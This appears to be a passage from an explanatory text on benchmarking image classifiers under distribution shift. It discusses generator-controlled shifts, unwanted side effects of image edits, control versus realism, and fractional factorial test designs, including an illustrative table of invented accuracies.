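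If 30% of the test region lies inside the training region, the intensity is 0.7. Accuracy fell steadily as the intensity rose, even when the pictures looked much the same to people. Data augmentation helped, but accuracy still dropped by around 10%. This design measures exactly how far the test data have moved, but the change has no name like "fog" or "viewpoint", so a developer can't tell whether it will occur in use.

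Dünkel and colleagues vary a named factor by an adjustable amount. They train a small add-on to an image generator for each class and each of 14 shifts, such as snow or cartoon style, and multiply its effect by a number s. At s = 0 the picture is unchanged, and higher values strengthen the shift, for example by adding more snow. They switch the add-on off during the early steps of generation, which fix the picture's layout, so mainly the appearance changes.

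The model that looks best can change with the strength of the shift. A standard vision transformer did better than the other architectures when the painting style was mild but worse when it was strong, so a test at only one strength would have missed the change in ranking.

A strong shift can also change the right answer. Many models failed suddenly at one level of cartoon style, and Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the models may have started predicting "comic book", which is also an ImageNet class. At high strengths, the original object can disappear. The automatic filter that Dünkel and colleagues used removed 88% of the pictures that no longer showed the right class and 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter based on CLIP removed 90% of the bad pictures but also 36% of the good ones. Many of the good pictures it removed were hard for classifiers, so using it made the models look more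 robust than they were.

### What else an edit changes

Generators can also edit an existing picture, which should change only the chosen factor. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) tested how often this works. They started with unsafe pictures and asked an editing model to remove only what made each one unsafe, such as a weapon. GPT-4o then checked each edit by answering about five yes-or-no questions about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same.

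This check rejected 72% of the edits. The researchers checked the rest by hand and rejected 23% of them, leaving about 22 usable edits out of every 100. The rejected edits include some that didn't make the intended change as well as some that changed something else, so 72% is not the rate of unwanted changes. In one unwanted change, the editor altered a flag's appearance for no reason.

Other studies measure unwanted changes separately. *Beyond Plausibility* (2026) scores 11 editors from 0 to 100 on how well they preserve the parts of a picture they were told to leave alone. Eight of them scored between 79 and 92, and the lowest scored 39. FLUX.1 Kontext, from the same family as the editor in *SafetyPairs*, scored highest, at 91.6. The pictures were charts, slides, web pages and graphics, so the scores may not carry over to photographs. A high score also doesn't mean that the editor made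 the requested change.

Side effects can also build up when a builder changes several factors one after another. *ACEdit* (2026) reports how consistent pictures were with the original after ten successive edits, on a scale from 1 to 5 (best). Its method scored 3.85, the model it builds on scored 3.03, and another method scored 1.29.

Comparing pixels is one way to catch unwanted changes. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) marks the area that should change, aligns the two pictures to correct for small distortions, and counts the changed pixels inside and outside the area. Without alignment, a tiny shift of the whole picture would change many pixels even though the content stayed the same. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) found that a common measure of pixel similarity greatly overstated the damage compared with a judge model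 that checked only for unrequested changes.

However, judges can miss changes that matter to a classifier. The rating scale in *DLEBench* (2026) counts altered objects but not changes to the overall texture, such as grain or a lighting filter. That is sensible for people who want a nice picture but risky for a robustness test, because grain alone can lower a network's accuracy by many points.

Sometimes it isn't even clear which features should stay the same. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) edits photographs of faces to change the person's apparent sex. A convincing edit has to change the beard or hairline too, so the researchers treat those as part of the factor and hair colour as separate. After an automatic filter, human annotators check that the intended attribute has changed and that others, such as blond or grey hair, have not. Another team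 could classify these features differently and get a different test set from the same photographs.

A builder can also measure the effect of the generator. Dünkel and colleagues compare each model's accuracy on shifted pictures with its accuracy on generated pictures without the shift, so flaws common to all generated pictures should largely cancel out. This baseline doesn't remove other changes that come with the shift. For example, a generator that learned about snow from web photographs may also give snowy scenes flatter light. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that such confounders remain and that the intended factor may not be the only cause of a failure.

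### Control against realism

Friedman and Chowers describe a gap between datasets that researchers can control and datasets that look real. Dünkel and colleagues' comparison with OOD-CV shows why this gap is hard to close. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's ordinary photographs and tested it on real and generated images of bad weather. Its accuracy on the generated images was about 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, with the largest drop in fog. Even at 3.0, the highest strength tested, the model was more accurate than on the real photographs.

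They conclude that the real photographs contain other difficulties besides the weather. But the generated weather may be too mild or too tidy, and we can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right. Further training a ResNet-50 on the whole collection raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R's real artworks by more than 10%, which is some evidence that the generated pictures capture real differences.

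The better test depends on the question. The maker of a self-driving car needs to know how well the car drives in real fog, including the poor light and wet lens that often come with it. A researcher who wants to know whether fog itself causes the errors needs pictures in which the light and lens stay the same, even if drivers never see such scenes.

Tests on real and edited pictures are most useful together. Tests on real French shop fronts showed that there is a problem, and edited pictures could help find its cause. If putting French signs on North American shops raised the error rate nearly as much as moving to France did, the signs would be the likely cause. If it made little difference, the researcher could try the buildings next. An edited test alone might reveal a weakness that never matters in practice.

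### Testing only some combinations

When a full factorial design is too large, researchers can test a chosen subset of the combinations, called a fractional factorial design. Three factors with two values each, such as country, camera and year, give eight combinations, and the table shows a standard choice of four. The accuracies are invented. In the first column of results, France lowers accuracy by 20 points, the old camera by 4 and the earlier year by 2, and the factors do not interact.

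| Country | Camera | Year | Accuracy, no interaction | Accuracy, camera and year interact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | New | 2019 | 80% | 80% |
| France | Old | 2019 | 56% | 56% |
| France | New | 2017 | 58% | 58% |
| North America | Old | 2017 | 74% | 66% |

The estimated effect of France is the average of the two French results minus the average of the other two. If the factors don't interact, this gives 57 − 77 = −20, which is correct. Changing one factor at a time would also take four test sets, but each estimate would use only two of them. Using all four, as this design does, halves the variance of each estimate if the random errors are independent and equally large.

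The last column shows the drawback of this design. There, the old camera and the earlier year together lower the score by an extra 8 points, so the same calculation gives 57 − 73 = −16, although the effect of France hasn't changed. With only these four test sets, nobody could tell an interaction between camera and year from a smaller effect of country. The design is therefore a good choice only if interactions are likely to be small, and the evidence from combined shifts suggests that they often aren't.

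Larger designs can leave out a greater share of the combinations. With four factors of three values each, nine well-chosen combinations out of 81 include every pair of values from two different factors exactly once. A one-at-a-time study would also use nine test sets, but it would miss 24 of the 54 pairs.

Jeon and colleagues limited the number of training shifts instead. They used 33 per dataset, leaving out cases where the same kind of shift affects several factors, on the grounds that earlier work had covered them.

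The choice of combinations can change the result considerably, as *Spawrious* shows. In one group of its tests, two breeds appear against one pair of backgrounds in training and the other two breeds against another pair. The test set swaps the pairs, so it contains only eight of the 24 possible pairings of breed and background. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training (ERM) scored 72.5% on the version labelled easy and 47.0% on the one labelled hard. Both versions used the same breeds, generator and test structure, and Lynch and colleagues give no theoretical reason for the difference.

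The researchers used ERM's scores to decide which versions to call easy and hard. This could put ERM at a disadvantage on the hard versions, much as noisy scores distorted the choice of pictures for ImageNetV2, but the results show no consistent sign of it. On the swapped-pairs test, CORAL led ERM by 9.5 points on the hard version and 7.4 on the easy one. In the other group of tests, where each breed has its own background, it led by 6.5 points on the hard version and 11.7 on the easy one. Researchers can avoid the risk by choosing combinations before they train any model, either at random or according to what users are likely to meet.
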